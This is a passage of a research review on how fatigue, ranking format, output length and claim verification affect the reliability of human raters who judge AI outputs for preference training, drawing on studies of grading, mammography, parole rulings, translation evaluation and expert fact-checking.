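In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analyzed about 10 million grades that human graders gave at a large American university through Canvas, software for collecting and grading students' work. Work that a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than work among the first ten. If scores follow a bell curve, a random piece from the first ten would outscore one from the later group about 56% of the time, instead of 50%. Comments on the later work were also more negative and less polite, even after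 the researchers adjusted for the score.

Canvas lists students by surname, but the decline in scores also appeared when graders worked in a roughly random order. Lower scores could mean that graders became careless or that they got better at finding mistakes. To tell which, Pei and colleagues counted regrade requests and found more for work marked later, even among work with the same score.

A weakness of that evidence is that the researchers defined a piece's place in the queue by the last time its grade changed. If a student complained and the grader changed the grade, the piece would move towards the end of the queue, which could link complaints to late positions even if the grader had been careful throughout. This probably doesn't explain the lower scores, since successful complaints usually raise a grade.

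*Hungry Professors?* (Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues, 2024) found a different result in 14,658 oral law exams at the University of Lausanne, which administrators had scheduled in an effectively random order. On a scale from 1 to 6, grades fell by 0.0048 points with each successive exam in a day, or about a tenth of a point over 20 exams. The decline disappeared once the researchers accounted for the students' program, because lower-scoring bachelor's students made up more of the late exams. Grades also tended to rise before the break and fall after it, the opposite of the pattern expected if examiners were affected by hunger or a need for rest.

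The mix of programs can't explain the Canvas result in the same way, because Pei and colleagues compared scores within each assignment. The tasks also differ, in that an examiner has to keep up a conversation with every student, while someone grading essays alone can start to skim, as a rater can.

### Vigilance in breast screening

Psychologists have found that people often get worse at repetitive visual tasks, such as watching a radar screen, the longer they do them. Reading breast scans looks like the same kind of task. According to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, readers in England typically examine scans from 30 to 50 women without a break, at about two women a minute.

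*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports no significant loss of vigilance among experts who read up to 200 women's scans in a row. They became faster and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests. The only other study of this found the same two changes, along with a small but significant drop in the share of cancers detected. Both results look more like readers gradually requiring stronger evidence for a recall than like a loss of vigilance. Readers who require stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms and may also miss a few more cancers.

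Breaks also seem to affect the standard readers apply. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) covers more than 170,000 cases read by seven people. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten.

Feeling tired is also a poor measure of accuracy. In *Take a break* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2023), 45 screeners read 40 three-dimensional scans, which took 106 minutes on average. Screeners who had a break rated their fatigue at 33%, compared with 44% for those who worked without one. Eye tracking also showed signs of greater fatigue in the blinks of those without a break. But breaks made no significant difference to accuracy, although *Take a break* notes that this may be because the screeners were experienced or the session was too short.

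These readers have practiced one quick task thousands of times, while a rater may spend half an hour on each report and have to follow an unfamiliar argument. The screening studies are therefore weak evidence that raters stay accurate, but they show that accuracy doesn't always fall when people work for a long time or feel tired.

### Learning can offset tiredness

Choice experiments are closer to rating because people have to weigh one option against another. A typical participant might choose between train journeys with different fares and travel times, then choose again between new ones. Economists estimate how strongly the differences between options determine the choices. This strength works like attention in Xing's formula, and it falls when people answer more randomly.

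In 1994, Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found in a single dataset that answers became more random from one choice to the next, and attributed this to fatigue. In 2012, Daly, Stephane Hess and David Hensher examined a larger group of surveys and found no clear decline in consistency in any of them. During a session, people can learn how the task works and what they care about, which may make up for growing tiredness.

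Whether people answer by mail or online may also matter. In 2008, Scott Savage and Donald Waldman reported that people who answered repeated questions about internet services by mail stayed consistent, while the quality of online respondents' answers declined. Many raters also work online, but the options in these experiments take seconds to read, so people get far more practice per hour than they would from ranking reports.

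### The parole judges

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero before a food break, then returned to about 65% afterwards. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges chose the easier option of leaving things as they were.

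Critics questioned whether the order of cases was random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard reported in 2011 that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. The original researchers replied that lawyers didn't account for the pattern. Bergonzoli and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out other explanations, such as better-organized lawyers arriving earlier in the morning.

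The length of the hearings could also explain part of the pattern. Favorable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.21. If a judge plans to stop after an hour and every ruling takes the average time for its type, eleven cases fit into the session only if no more than one ruling is favorable. Sessions that reach an eleventh case will therefore consist almost entirely of refusals, however alert the judge is. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original analysis overestimated the effect. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* goes further and argues that no psychological mechanism could produce such a large drop.

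In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), including two of the original researchers, analyzed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. They found a smaller decline, from about 60% to 30%. It remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. Some decline therefore seems likely in these hearings, but the original fall to nearly zero isn't a reliable estimate of its size. Neither dataset included measures of how tired the judges were or whether their later rulings were worse.

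### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues drew on research suggesting that repeated decisions use up mental resources. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces decision fatigue to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control draws on a limited supply. Psychologists call the loss of this supply ego depletion. They usually test for it by giving people a task that requires self-control and checking whether they do worse on a second one.

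Two large multi-laboratory studies undermine the claim that self-control runs out within minutes. A 2010 review of published experiments had put the average effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants ran the same experiment and found an effect of 0.04. A project with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants, which published its results in 2021, found 0.06. Neither of the later results was distinguishable from zero. The experiments used short tasks, so they provide little evidence about a full day of reading.

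### A stronger test with nurses

Researchers who look for decision fatigue in existing records can define tiredness and worse decisions in many ways, so some patterns will look like fatigue by chance. For *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They collected data on 231,076 calls to a Swedish health advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care.

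For part of the afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started. On average, the first group had worked 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, and the second had worked 0.6 hours and handled about four. Andersson and colleagues used rational inattention, the theory behind Xing's model, to predict that tired nurses would gather less information and give their own most common rating more often. They also expected tired nurses to choose higher urgency ratings to be safe.

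The study found no evidence for either prediction in 9,648 calls from the overlapping shifts, or in 4,940 calls from before and after breaks. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as probable if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

The median call lasted 6.6 minutes, about as long as it takes to read a 1,500-word output, so these calls are a closer comparison than breast screening. But a nurse can't skim a call, because the caller will reply or ask another question. The researchers also didn't measure whether the ratings were correct, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes without giving their usual rating more often.

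Research in finance suggests the opposite. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes an analysis of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings. Forecasts were less accurate, and relied more on rules of thumb, when analysts had already issued many that day. Researchers can check these forecasts against actual earnings, but analysts may leave the companies they care least about until last. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports a decision fatigue effect among bank credit officers, who couldn't control the order of their cases.

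### What is known about AI raters

In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues discuss fatigue, growing experience and motivation as separate influences on raters. In 2023, they knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this kind of work. They warn that later tasks may consistently get worse verdicts if the task order isn't random.

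The times per comparison from *PERSONAJUDGE* and the experiment with story pairs are averages and medians for each study or reader, so they don't show whether people sped up or became less consistent as they went on.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such changes but don't measure an effect. Their main concern is distress. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. Most of the evidence they cite of this strain comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from preference ranking.

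Their arithmetic also applies to tiredness. If a rater's state changes the chance of preferring an output by some amount, the average change in the data is:

shift in the data = share of verdicts given in that state × change in preference

In one of their illustrations, raters give 20% of verdicts in the altered state, which raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of output by 15 percentage points. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47. Collecting more verdicts under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, whereas mistakes in random directions would tend to cancel out.

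Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether verdicts drift within a session after accounting for the topic, the model and changes to the instructions. Finding no such drift in records that identify the raters would count against their hypothesis. Preference datasets often include timestamps but seldom record breaks, workload or time on task, which the check also needs. Timestamps can show gaps between verdicts, but a 40-minute gap could be a lunch break or a careful reading of two long reports.

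### Why tiredness could matter more in a ranking

A rater who compares pairs all day also gets tired, but is about equally tired for both outputs in a pair. Verdicts on later pairs may be less reliable, but neither output is at a particular disadvantage. A rater who ranks several outputs together may be more tired for the last than for the first, because the reading is spread over a much longer period. With nine 1,500-word outputs, the rater starts the last one about 50 minutes after the first. With six reports of the length in *DRBench Pro*, the gap is about 75 minutes.

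How tiredness affects the last output's ranking depends on what has changed in the rater. A rater who has become less vigilant may miss its errors and rank it too high. Suppose the first and last outputs each contain one serious error, and the rater's chance of catching it falls from 80% to 60% over the session. The rater will catch only the first error 32% of the time and only the last error 12% of the time, which gives the last output an unearned advantage. If the rater has become stricter, the last output will seem worse than it is. If the rater has lost motivation, its ranking may depend on its length and layout. These effects could partly cancel out in an average over many rankings and still make individual rankings wrong.

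A break in the middle might restore the rater's attention, but the screening data suggest it could also lead the rater to judge the outputs read after it by a different standard from those read before.

None of the experiments on marking, screening, nursing or repeated choices varied both the number of items people compared at once and how long they had already worked. A direct test could have some raters read a report as the sixth in a ranking, and others read the same report in a pair after 75 minutes of unrelated comparisons. Both groups would be about equally tired, so if the first group missed more planted errors, the cause would probably be the demands of the ranking. A third group could read the report in a pair at the start of the day, which would show how many of the missed errors were due to tiredness alone.

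## How the number and length of outputs affect the reliability of a ranking

Raters who skim, tire or favor outputs shown in one position give less consistent verdicts. The harm depends partly on how developers turn verdicts into scores, because misjudging one output affects a ranking of nine differently from a comparison of two. It also depends on whether raters become less consistent when they rank more or longer outputs. The usual statistical models include a parameter for consistency, which helps separate these two factors.

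### From verdicts to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers one output to another depends on the gap between their scores and on the rater's consistency, c:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × (score of A − score of B)))

This is Xing's formula without the default, with c in place of attention. With a gap of 1 between the scores, the rater prefers A 62% of the time if c is 0.5, 73% if c is 1 and 88% if c is 2. Doubling c has the same effect as doubling every gap, so a researcher testing whether longer lists make raters less consistent has to keep the outputs the same and change only how many of them raters see at once.

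The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Write w for e^(c × score). The chance that a rater ranks four outputs in the order A, B, C, D is then:

P(A, B, C, D) = wA / (wA + wB + wC + wD) × wB / (wB + wC + wD) × wC / (wC + wD)

If the four scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and c is 1, the rater gets the whole order right 31% of the time. With nine outputs spaced the same way, this falls to 3%, even though the rater is just as consistent. In both cases, the rater puts any two neighboring outputs in the right order 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a separate pair. A fall in accuracy on the same pairs would be evidence that people judge worse when they see more outputs, but fewer perfect rankings alone would not be.

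InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and trained the reward model to reduce the following quantity, called the loss:

loss for one ranking = −(sum of log P(higher-ranked output wins) over all pairs) / (K(K − 1)/2)

If the reward model gives the higher-ranked output a 73% chance of winning, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If the rater had ranked the two outputs the other way round, the pair would add 1.31, and training would push the scores towards the opposite order. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every ranking the same total weight, so each pair carries a sixth of that weight in a ranking of four outputs and a thirty-sixth in a ranking of nine.

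### What one misplaced output does

If a rater wrongly ranks the best of four outputs last, the mistake reverses three of the six pairs (50%). With nine outputs, the same mistake reverses more pairs but a smaller share of the total, eight of 36 (22%).

Ranking more outputs also gives the rater more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a rater has a 5% chance of misreading each output and putting it last. Moving a randomly chosen output to last place reverses an average of 1.5 pairs in a ranking of four and four pairs in a ranking of nine. The ranking of nine also has more outputs to misread, but it has more pairs in total, so about 5% of pairs are wrong in both cases. Adding outputs doesn't by itself raise the error rate, but it makes errors cluster because one misreading can reverse several pairs.

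These clusters mean that 36 pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 separate verdicts. Plackett–Luce gives a way to measure the difference. When outputs are nearly equal in quality, a full ranking determines their scores about as precisely as this number of independent pairwise verdicts:

2 × (K − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K))

Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise verdicts, but together they are worth only about 3.8 separate verdicts. Ranking nine outputs gives 36, worth about 12.3 separate verdicts. Picking only the best of four is worth 1.5.

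When InstructGPT's developers shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

Rankings also hide some inconsistent judgments. A rater who compares outputs in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the developer can then see that something is wrong. A single ranking can't contain such a cycle, even if the rater was confused.

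### Whether the lower ranks are noisier

Plackett–Luce uses the same c for every choice in a ranking. But people may think hard about their favorite and care little whether an option comes seventh or eighth. In 1987, the economists Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud proposed a way to test this by letting c differ from one choice to the next. For a ranking of four, c has one value for picking the winner, another for picking the runner-up and a third for ordering the last two. If separate values fit the data better than a single value by more than chance would explain, people's consistency changed as they moved down the list. Counting errors at each rank wouldn't work, because the first choice has four options and the last has only two.

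Later studies often found that lower ranks were less reliable. In 1992, Moshe Ben-Akiva, Takayuki Morikawa and Fumiaki Shiroishi reported that estimates of what people wanted changed depending on how far down the rankings the researchers went. One remedy is to discard the lower ranks. In 2012, Dennis Fok, Richard Paap and Bram van Dijk suggested another, a model in which some people can order only their top few options and arrange the rest at random.

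Jin Yan and Hong Il Yoo questioned the usual interpretation in 2014, showing that c can appear to fall even if people rank every option with equal care. This can happen because Plackett–Luce assumes a specific distribution of random errors. If the real errors follow a different pattern, the model fits some ranks worse than others. A drop in c is therefore a reason to look more closely at the lower ranks, but it doesn't prove that raters stopped paying attention.

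Most of this research concerns consumer choices, where each option takes seconds to read. Long outputs are another reason to expect noise, because a rater who stops reading a report partway may know only that it isn't the best. The all-pairs loss still gives the order of the eighth and ninth outputs the same weight as the order of the first and second.

### Ranking five translations at once

The longest record of people ranking five texts at once comes from WMT, an annual machine translation workshop that runs a contest between systems. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) analyzed about 7,700 rankings from the 2010 contest, covering eight language combinations. For each ranking, the rater saw a single original sentence, a human translation for reference and five translations to rank from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking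 gave ten pairs of translations, or about 75,800 pairs in total.

Kappa between raters averaged 0.49, or agreement on about 66% of pairs. This conversion uses the WMT organizers' assumption that two people would agree on a third of pairs by chance, since each comparison has three possible outcomes (A wins, B wins or a tie). When the same person ranked the same translations again, kappa was 0.65, or about 77% agreement. Disagreement between raters may therefore come more from individuals' inconsistency than from differences in taste.

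Some pairs were easy to judge because they included the human translation, which the organizers sometimes placed among the five to catch careless raters. Raters judged it at least as good as the other translation 96% of the time. When Bojar and colleagues excluded these pairs, agreement reached 0.4, a conventional threshold for "moderate" agreement, only for sentences of up to about ten words. Half of the sentences were 20 words or longer. The researchers advised WMT to show fewer translations per screen or to split long sentences into shorter segments.

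Five translations of a 20-word sentence come to about 100 words, so agreement was weak even with much less than a page of text. But the analysis doesn't show that length overloaded the raters. Longer sentences are harder to translate, and one system may get the beginning right while another gets the end right, so two careful people could reasonably disagree about which is better. The screens were designed to show five translations, so the advice to show fewer rests on judgment, not on a comparison with smaller sets.

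The lower ranks seem to have added little to the final result. Bojar and colleagues scored each system by how often it came first or tied for first on its screen, and got nearly the same order of systems as when they used all ten pairs from each screen. They point out that raters could work much faster if they only had to identify the best translation. But they took the winners from full rankings, and people who only have to pick a winner might read the other translations less carefully.

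WMT combined the rankings into an official score that counted a tie as a success, which favored systems that resembled many others. One English–Czech system won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons and another 62.1%, but the second had more outright wins (49.4% to 45.0%). Bojar and colleagues recommend ignoring ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses, which puts the two systems almost level, at 56.7% and 56.6%.

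*Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) tested whether any order could fit the raters' verdicts. Lopez took 25 sets of rankings from the 2010 and 2011 contests and recorded which system in each pair raters preferred more often. Sixteen sets contained cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. For the French–English systems of 2010, even the best possible order contradicted the equivalent of 61 verdicts, and the official order contradicted 107.

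Some of these cycles have causes other than confused raters. The French–English contest had about 28 comparisons for each pair of systems, and the best order contradicted only results with leads of one to six votes. Chance can easily produce leads that small between similar systems. The official score also introduced errors that weren't in the raters' judgments. In one 2011 contest, it ranked a system third even though that system had beaten every other one head to head.

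WMT later stopped using these rankings. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence of methods. WMT had adopted ranking in 2007 because raters agreed with each other more than they did on five-point scales. In 2016, it used direct assessment, in which a person scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. This method needs at least 15 judgments per item to be reliable, and as translation systems improved, it sometimes placed good human translations below machine ones. In 2021, WMT began having experts mark individual errors in context. Low agreement between raters was a known weakness of the rankings, but these changes had several causes and don't establish that five translations were too many to compare.

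### Choosing from four, ordering ten and ordering thirteen

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers picked the best of four outputs. OpenAI's researchers showed four at a time so that labelers had to read and understand each request only once. They trained the reward model on the probability of picking the winner from all four, which is the first step of the Plackett–Luce ranking model.

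When the researchers chose from four outputs themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers on 38% of choices when the aim was positive sentiment and 46% when it was a good summary. Corrected for chance, the three agreement rates are about 0.47, 0.17 and 0.28. InstructGPT's 73% agreement on pairs is about 0.45 after the same correction, close to the researchers' agreement with each other, so choosing from four doesn't look clearly harder than ranking.

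The low agreement with labelers probably has little to do with the number of outputs, since the researchers also chose from four. Length can't explain it either, at least for sentiment, because each output was only 24 tokens long, or about 18 words. More likely, the labelers understood the task differently. The best two outputs could also have been almost equally good, since the four often came from the same model.

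The search experiment by Joachims and colleagues hints more directly that larger sets reduce agreement. Judges ranked the snippets from one page of search results, usually ten, by relevance. When two judges each had a preference between two snippets, they preferred the same one 89.5% of the time. In the second phase, the judges ranked all the results that a student had seen while working on a question, which could come from several searches, and agreement fell to 82.5%.

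Joachims and colleagues suspect that the larger sets and a less concise setup both contributed to the fall. But the second phase also used different students' searches and different snippets. The figures also leave out pairs that either judge considered tied, so if judges used more ties in one phase, the remaining pairs would differ in difficulty between phases.

The largest sets are in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, where six crowdworkers each ranked 13 answers to each of 50 questions. They took an average of 5.8 minutes per set, or about 27 seconds per answer. The researchers measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the tops of two lists and gives most of the weight to the first five places. Agreement averaged 0.54. Identical lists score close to 1, and two random orders of 13 answers would score about 0.31, so the workers agreed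 only moderately. The researchers used rankings to avoid comparing all 78 pairs of answers for each question, and they acknowledge that the task's difficulty may have lowered the data's quality.

In the same study, other workers compared pairs of answers, and their overlap was lower, between 0.39 and 0.50. This isn't a fair comparison between formats, because each of these workers saw only 15 different pairs per question, chosen at random, and the researchers had to construct ranked lists from them. Two of the three tests also added misleading or irrelevant statements, such as a false claim that 85% of people preferred one of the answers.

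### Studies in which larger sets did as well as pairs

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that people made slightly fewer errors when they compared groups of video clips than when they compared two clips at a time. Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning judged clips of a simulated one-legged robot, spending 21 minutes giving feedback with each of two tools. With one tool, they chose the better of two clips. With the other, they looked at a map of all the clips, put some into two groups and chose the better group, which produced several preferences at once.

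The robot's movement had a known score, so the researchers could count mistakes instead of relying on agreement. The error rate was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs, and people recorded 86.7% more preferences with groups in the same time. Kompatscher and colleagues don't report a significance test for the error rates, and with only ten participants, a difference of two percentage points could be due to chance.

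The cause would be uncertain even if the difference were real. People using groups could choose which clips to compare, and they may have chosen ones that were easier to tell apart. Combining several clips into a group also averages out some of the errors in judging each one. Participants didn't have to order the clips within a group, which is much of the work of ranking. One of the most successful participants still found the group tool more mentally demanding.

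Each extra preference from a group may add little, as tests with simulated raters in the same paper illustrate. Groups produced an average of 1,209 preferences, compared with 400 for pairs, and the robots trained on groups scored higher on average, but not significantly. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of preferences, robots trained on groups did significantly worse. The advantage of groups came from the number of preferences, as one would expect if preferences from the same verdict contain overlapping information.

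In a larger experiment, Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested six formats for collecting judgments from 360 people. They wrote up the study, *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, in 2022 but released it only in 2026. The formats included rating one item, choosing between two, and several ways of rating or ranking a longer list. Half of the participants judged machine-written summaries of news articles, and half judged photos with adjusted colors. After each round, software used their answers to propose new versions, for up to 20 rounds per article or photo.

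People spent longer on each screen when it showed more summaries, but they took about as long per summary in a ranking as in a pair. This is some evidence that people don't immediately start to skim when a list gets longer. Simple ratings and rankings of several items didn't significantly improve the software's results compared with pairs.

Ou and colleagues recommend a hybrid format, in which people place items on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent" and can see the resulting order. They write that it outperformed the other formats in both tasks. Their figures for how well the software learned people's preferences support this for photos but not for summaries, where the hybrid had no significant advantage over the other two ranking formats and scored lower than comparing items in pairs.

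This experiment measured time, satisfaction and the software's progress, but not whether people ranked the items correctly, because there was no correct order. The software also used different methods to learn from ratings, pairs and rankings, so a difference between formats could be due to those methods. A short news summary also strains memory far less than a long report does.

### Longer texts

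The clearest figures on length come from comparisons of two outputs. Song and colleagues had professional translators judge translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. The same three translators judged each text in all three formats. Song and colleagues divided the texts into thirds by length and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

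| Translation | Average length in English words | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 11 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| English to German | 73 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| English to German | 129 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Chinese to English | 13 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Chinese to English | 28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
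| Chinese to English | 53 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

In both side-by-side formats, translators agreed most on the shortest texts. When they chose between two German translations, agreement roughly halved from the shortest third of the texts to the longest third. Agreement didn't fall steadily with length in every case. The individual German figures are also uncertain because each third contains only about 35 texts.

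Song and colleagues suggest that choosing without marking errors increases cognitive load, because translators have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once. The one-at-a-time column gives this some support. Agreement there was highest on the longest texts for German, whereas it should have fallen if long texts were simply harder to judge. Another possible reason is that two short translations are often both correct, which makes it easy to agree on a tie.

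A second text gives people more to remember, but it can also help them judge the first more consistently. For Chinese to English, when two translations contained the same error, translators marked it in the same place 67.5% of the time when they saw the translations side by side and 26.8% of the time when they saw them separately. For English to German, the figures were 78.7% and 45.1%.

Besides layout, the formats differed in when the translators used them. They marked single translations in 2023, for another project, and did the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had already seen the material and had more experience. The study also compared only one text with two, so it can't show whether a fourth or fifth would help or hurt. Even the longest German texts were less than a tenth of the length of a 1,500-word output.

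More text can also make judgments easier. In the second phase of the search experiment, Joachims and colleagues used the same procedure for full web pages as for snippets, and judges agreed 86.4% of the time on the pages, compared with 82.5% on the snippets. A snippet may contain too little information to show whether a page is useful, which judges can see from the full page. Extra length in an AI report may likewise help if it contains evidence the rater needs, but hurt if it gives the rater more separate points to weigh.

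### How much consistency a ranking can lose

None of these studies measured c for the same long outputs in both pairs and rankings. We can still calculate how far c would have to fall before rankings became a worse use of a rater's time than pairs. The information in a verdict on two close outputs is proportional to c squared, as with attention in Xing's model.

A rater could judge two fresh pairs in the time it takes to read four equally long outputs once. Ranking the four is worth 3.8 verdicts if c stays the same, so it is the better use of time unless c falls by more than 28%. A rater who picks the better of two close outputs 60% of the time in a separate pair could drop to about 57% in the ranking before the advantage disappeared. With nine outputs, c could fall by up to 40%, which would lower the same rater's accuracy to about 56%.

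This margin depends on the rater remembering each output after a single reading. If the rater has to reread all four, they could compare four new pairs in the same time, and the ranking would be slightly worse than those pairs even if the rater stayed just as consistent. With nine outputs, the ranking would keep a small advantage only if c fell by less than about 15%. The calculation covers only random errors, not a shared bias such as a preference for the longest report.

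## What experts can check in long technical outputs

To find out whether a technical report is true, a rater has to check its claims against papers, data or running code. The time this takes depends more on how many claims the report makes and where the evidence for them is than on the report's length. A pilot study in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that one research report can contain hundreds of checkable claims, and that a single difficult claim can take hours to settle.

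*One note in three* (2026) gives a small example of why these times vary. A clinician checked 16 suspected errors in AI-written notes about medical appointments. Errors that the clinician could judge from the note and a quoted passage took less than 90 seconds each. The slowest to check was a missing working diagnosis, because confirming it meant going through the whole transcript. A rater can check a false statement in a report against its source, but can only notice an omission by knowing what the report should have covered. Comparing several reports may help raters notice omissions, since one report may mention a point that the others leave out.

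### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues tested how well experts check research reports under favorable conditions. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each wrote six research questions in areas where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Research agents from OpenAI and Google and an open-source agent wrote the reports, and each expert chose the three they felt most confident checking. The main test set covers 15 reports, so at three each, probably only five experts contributed to it.

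The researchers selected about 40 one-sentence claims from each report, favoring those that were central to its argument or that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. Experts decided whether the scientific literature supported each claim, contradicted it or left it unsettled, and a claim failed if any part of it failed.

Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence. For example, they credited two studies of antibiotic resistance to each other's authors, and they changed the stated frequency of a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. The other 23 were true claims with a narrow scope and a clear citation. When the researchers later revealed the hidden tests, the experts confirmed 99.3% of the answers.

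Without AI help, the experts got 60.8% of the hidden tests right (87 of 143). They knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, and they reported high confidence in their verdicts. Indifference or ignorance of the field therefore probably does not explain most of their mistakes.

### How the planted errors affect the figure

The 60.8% depends heavily on the mix of true and false claims. Anyone who rejected all 143 test claims would have scored 84%, and anyone who accepted them all would have scored 16%. Among the ordinary claims, only 27% turned out to be unsupported, so accepting everything would have been right 73% of the time. The same overall score is compatible with very different abilities:

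| True test claims accepted | Planted errors caught | Expected accuracy on ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|
| 23 of 23 (100%) | 64 of 120 (53%) | 87% |
| 14 of 23 (61%) | 73 of 120 (61%) | 61% |
| 0 of 23 (0%) | 87 of 120 (73%) | 20% |

The last column assumes that experts judge ordinary claims as accurately as test claims of the same kind. The bottom row is implausible, but experts could well be near the top row if they accept claims unless they find evidence against them. They would then judge 87% of ordinary claims correctly but miss nearly half of the errors, and about one in seven of the claims they accepted would be false. The share of errors caught (between 53% and 73%) is more useful for oversight than the overall score.

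The 27% probably overstates how many claims are unsupported across whole reports, because the sample was weighted toward doubtful claims. Planted errors may also be harder or easier to find than the agents' own. The researchers designed the planted errors to look plausible, whereas some of the agents' errors were claims with no identifiable source.

### Judging disputes raised by AI agents

In three further rounds, the experts acted as auditors. An AI agent checked the same claims, and when its verdict differed from the current one, the expert compared the reasons for each verdict and decided which were stronger. The researchers used a better agent each time but didn't tell the experts how good it was. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4% after the first audit, to between 85% and 86% after the second, and to 90.9% after the third.

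Huang and colleagues also give a breakdown of the hidden tests that matches the score after the first audit. When the agent was right and the expert had been wrong, experts accepted the correction on 32 of 40 claims. When the agent was wrong and the expert had been right, experts kept their original verdict on 19 of 23. Both were right on 64 of the remaining claims and wrong on 16, and the experts corrected none of those 16. An auditor has no reason to recheck a claim when the expert and the agent agree on it, even if both are wrong.

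It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agents, because no comparison group rechecked its verdicts without one. The final verdicts also reflect more work. The experts returned to many of the claims several times, and the three audits together took about half as much time as the first round.

Building the full set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim. The first round took roughly two-thirds of the time spent on the test set. If that share holds for the full set, an unaided check would take about 17 minutes per claim, or about 11 hours for 40 claims from one report. Reading a 5,000-word report takes 21 minutes. Checking 40 claims from each of four reports would take more than a working week.

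### Agreement without correctness

Raters can agree with each other without being accurate, although researchers often treat agreement as a sign that verdicts are reliable. Suppose two experts each give the right yes-or-no verdict 60.8% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 52% of claims. If one copies the other, they will agree on every claim, but each will still be right only 60.8% of the time.

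Huang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their pilot study. People who checked reports slightly outside their specialty often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. For example, a specialist in training language models might be asked to check a report on how those models retrieve documents. Annotators also became less attentive as they worked through a long report. The researchers describe both patterns but didn't measure them.

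Experts can also agree often just because they give nearly every item the same verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual points from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human reviewer's point was correct, but kappa was only 0.12, because they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts, was 0.81 for the same data. The verdicts can therefore look almost random or almost unanimous depending on the statistic, and neither statistic measures whether the scientists were right.

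Even small disagreements between experts can hide the effect a study is trying to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI-written analyses of lung cancer data. Their ratings of overall quality differed by an average of 0.67 points, while the two types of system differed by only 0.39. The sample was small, so the result illustrates the risk of using two raters but doesn't reliably estimate how often experts disagree.

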